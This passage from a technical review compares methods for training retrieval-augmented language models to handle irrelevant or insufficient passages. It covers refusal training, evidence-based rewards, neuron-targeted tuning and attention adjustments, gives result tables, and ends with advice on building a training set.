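After hard training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 32% of the Natural Questions prompts without a relevant passage. Under the payoffs from the section on declining, answering all of these prompts is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47 times the reward for a right one, which may be true for a trivia assistant but not for an office help desk.

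The obvious alternative is to train on refusals. The researchers who introduced sufficient context tried this with Mistral-7B and 2,000 examples from MuSiQue or HotpotQA. They either kept every correct answer as the target or replaced 400 targets with "I don't know". In one version they chose the 400 at random, and in another they chose only examples with insufficient context. The table shows the percentage of right, declined and wrong answers:

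| Training | MuSiQue: right / declined / wrong | HotpotQA: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Correct answers only | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| 400 random refusals | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| 400 refusals, insufficient context only | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Every trained version declined to answer less often and gave more wrong answers than the untrained model, even when a fifth of its training targets were refusals.

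Two details of the experiment probably contributed. Only 44% of the HotpotQA questions the researchers drew on had sufficient context, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples lacked it. With 400 refusals, about 720 examples still trained the model to answer without enough evidence. The results also varied widely between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the researchers kept the one with the most right answers, which favours a model that rarely declines. The experiment therefore shows that adding some refusals is not enough, but training with consistent targets might still teach a model to decline.

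### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

Training a model to write a rationale before its answer can make it look for evidence first. The study that proposed placing the best passages at both ends of the prompt compared this with training on answers alone. It fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini-1.0-Pro on a mixture of questions, conversations, claims to verify and multiple-choice tests, each with retrieved passages, then tested the models on nine other datasets.

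Models trained on passages with only the answer as the target were more accurate than both ordinary chat models with retrieval and models fine-tuned without passages. Their accuracy also fell less as the number of passages grew. In a second version, the target began with a paragraph, written by Gemini-1.5-Pro, that identified the relevant passages. This raised accuracy further, but Gemini-1.5-Pro is a stronger model, so the gain may come partly from its reasoning as well as from practice in judging relevance. The trained model also has to write such a paragraph for every question, which makes each answer slower.

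In the same experiments, with 50,000 training examples in total, a mixture of four data sources gave better results on HotpotQA than any single source. Mixing passages from BM25 and e5 worked best, even when the model later received passages from a different retriever. Training Gemma with the full 40 passages gave the best results at every retrieval depth tested, including those below 40.

*Lost in the Noise* uses reinforcement learning, as ReCon does. The questions in its training data come with distractors, a helpful hint, both or neither. One version rewards only a correct final answer, so a correct answer based on the hint earns the same reward as one based on memory or luck.

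The second version adds a "rationale-aware reward." To earn it, the model must copy or paraphrase the helpful text into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model must find that this part matches the reference text. The share of reasoning chains misled by distractors fell steadily during training.

The table shows the mean score on NoisyBench's three RAG datasets with hard negatives:

| Model | No training | Better prompt, no training | Supervised training | Reward for answer only | Reward for answer and evidence |
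|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

The combined reward gave the highest average score across all 11 datasets for every model and kind of noise. Its advantage is less clear on the RAG datasets, where the DeepSeek model did better when only the answer earned a reward, and the prompt alone produced almost all of the largest model's gain. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 57.7 on these datasets with the combined reward and 58.2 with no training.

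One of the paper's averages is also wrong. The January 2026 version gives Qwen3-4B an average of 55.5 with random documents and the combined reward, a 55% improvement over no training. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.7, so the improvement is 25%. The combined reward still beats the answer-only reward, which averaged 38.1.

Supervised training on the same data lowered the overall average in eight of nine cases. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. The other studies in this section mostly found gains from supervised training, but they trained models on short factual questions like those in their tests. Most of NoisyBench tests other abilities, where forgetting can do more damage. The gains from training with rewards may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers generated the hard negatives for training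 and testing by the same procedure.

### Does careful selection still matter for strong models?

Ding and colleagues argue that complicated training brings little benefit once a model is strong enough. They fine-tuned models on four question sets, using different passages or losses, and tested them with the top five passages from Contriever. "Random result" in the table means a random choice from the 20 passages retrieved for the question, so it is often a distractor and sometimes contains the answer. IRM is a loss that penalises differences in performance between kinds of context, much as RAAT does, but uses their variance. The figures are average F1:

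| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.4 | 44.6 |
| Passage with the answer, if found | 51.5 | 56.7 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| Top result | 53.5 | 59.0 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| Random result | 53.1 | 58.9 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Passage for another question | 51.9 | 56.6 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| RetRobust | 52.2 | 58.5 | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| RAAT | 51.0 | 54.4 | not tested | not tested |
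| IRM | 57.7 | 58.0 | 48.1 | 51.2 |

The gap between the best and worst training method in the table shrank from 6.7 points for Llama-2 to 4.6 for Llama-3, and from 2.2 for Qwen1.5 to 0.9 for Qwen2.5. For the newer model in each pair, using the top search result worked best.

Training Llama-3 on passages retrieved for another question, which hold no useful evidence, still raised its score by 10.7 points. Much of the improvement from training must therefore have come from something other than reading the passages better, such as learning to give the short answers that score well on F1.

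Ding and colleagues also tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that models of up to 3 billion did better with passages that contain the answer, while larger ones did better with random results. But on Natural Questions, the gap between the best and worst of four ways of selecting passages didn't shrink steadily with size. It was 2.9 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, between 0.6 and 1.3 points for all the larger Qwen2.5 models, and 3.0 points for Llama-2-70B. The generation of the model seems to matter more than its size.

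When the researchers trained Llama-3 only on HotpotQA and tested it on the other three sets, random results and IRM gave F1 scores within about 1.2 points of each other. This makes it less likely that the simple method worked only because the training and test questions were alike.

The study's main weakness is that it doesn't separate prompts that contain the answer from those that don't. In the experiment by Amiraz and colleagues, the hard and reranked training sets differed by only 2.4 points overall on Natural Questions, but this average combined a 12-point gain on one type of prompt with a 3-point loss on the other. Two training methods with similar average scores could therefore produce models that behave very differently when retrieval fails.

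Training also widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which matters if a system declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. On HotpotQA, untrained Llama-3 gave the tokens of its right answers an average probability of 97.5% and those of its wrong answers 91.3%. After training on random results, the averages were 96.5% and 83.6%, so the gap roughly doubled. Ding and colleagues cite the untrained model's gap as a reason strong models need less training, but these figures suggest that even simple training could make a confidence threshold more useful.

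### Newer methods compared with simple training

Two methods from 2026 test the argument from different directions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, change only selected parts of the model. Their method, NeuRIT, works in three steps:

1. **Find the neurons that respond to passages.** For about 400 questions, measure how much each neuron's activity changes when a passage is added, and how strongly that change affects the probability of the answer. Keep 100 neurons tied to relevant passages, 100 tied to irrelevant ones and 30 tied to both.
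2. **Train the model to stop.** Adjust only the neurons tied to irrelevant passages, so that the model ends its output at once when the passages are useless.
3. **Train it to extract evidence.** Adjust all three groups, together with the three layers where the last two groups are most concentrated. The target is a summary of the relevant information, which GPT-4.1 mini wrote.

Training raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy over seven datasets from 60.1% to 66.3%, although all the training questions came from HotpotQA. InstructRAG scored 60.1%, and PA-RAG, the strongest earlier method tested, scored 64.2%. Llama-2-13B scored 59.9% without training on noisy passages, but its RetRobust version scored 56.1%, so such training can make a model worse on questions unlike those it trained on.

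The choice of layers produced most of NeuRIT's gain. These are average scores over five of the datasets:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 62.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same summaries | 62.3% |
| NeuRIT with layers chosen from random neurons | 63.7% |
| NeuRIT without the neuron updates in step 3 | 68.2% |
| Full NeuRIT | 68.5% |

The full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.1 points, but this is weak evidence against simple training on answers. The fine-tuned baseline, which gained only 0.2 points, was trained to write summaries and then tested on answering questions. Lee and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on answers with the top search results, which would settle the matter. NeuRIT's gains over untrained models were also smaller for Qwen2.5-14B (2.6 points), Qwen3-8B (2.8) and Mistral-7B (1.5).

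NeuRIT's second step is supposed to teach the model to decline to answer, but the tests don't measure this. When the passages lacked the answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model making up fewer answers. But a model that had learned to decline would score lower on this measure, so the result is better evidence that the model recalls more answers from memory. They don't report the number of wrong answers, which would test their claim.

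The other method comes from Liu and colleagues, who argued that noise filtering is inherently difficult. Ordinary fine-tuning adds an adjustment to the score that determines how much attention one token gives another. Liu and colleagues show that to keep the attention among relevant tokens within 5% of its original pattern, these adjustments must differ by no more than about 0.05. Noise tokens, meanwhile, need a large negative adjustment. They therefore pass each adjustment x through a function before adding it:

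g(x) = the larger of ξ × tanh(x) and x, if x is positive or zero
g(x) = the smaller of the two, if x is negative

The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off at a limit set by ξ. With ξ = 3, adjustments of 1 and 2 become about 2.3 and 2.9, so the adjustments for two relevant tokens move closer together. Adjustments of −1 and 1 become about −2.3 and 2.3, so those for noise and evidence move further apart.

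The method helped, but less than the ordinary fine-tuning it builds on. These are average scores over five datasets when all five passages came from a normal search:

| Model | No training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the function g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 12.6 to 16.0 points, and the function added 1.6 to 2.6. The large gains from ordinary fine-tuning also weaken the theory behind the method. The 5% limit matters only if the original attention pattern is already the best one, and they suggest that changing it does little harm.

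The 2026 results support a narrower version of Ding and colleagues' claim. Simple training can produce most of the improvement, but a better method can still add a few points for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. None of these studies fine-tuned a leading 2026 model, which would gain less if the trend continues.

### Building a training set

A team should try a better prompt first, since this improved the largest model in *Lost in the Noise* almost as much as reinforcement learning did. If a small open model still misreads its passages, a sensible first training set pairs the team's own questions with the top results from its retriever, in shuffled order. Hard distractors are worth adding if the model often fails when retrieval misses the evidence.

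The team must then choose the target for examples with insufficient context. If the system may answer from memory, the team can test the model before this training by asking it each question several times without passages. The target is then the correct answer if the model usually answers correctly, and "I don't know" otherwise. If every answer needs a source, the target should always be a refusal. The studies above tested neither rule, so the team should count right, wrong and declined answers separately, with and without sufficient context, and choose the checkpoint by a score that penalises wrong answers.
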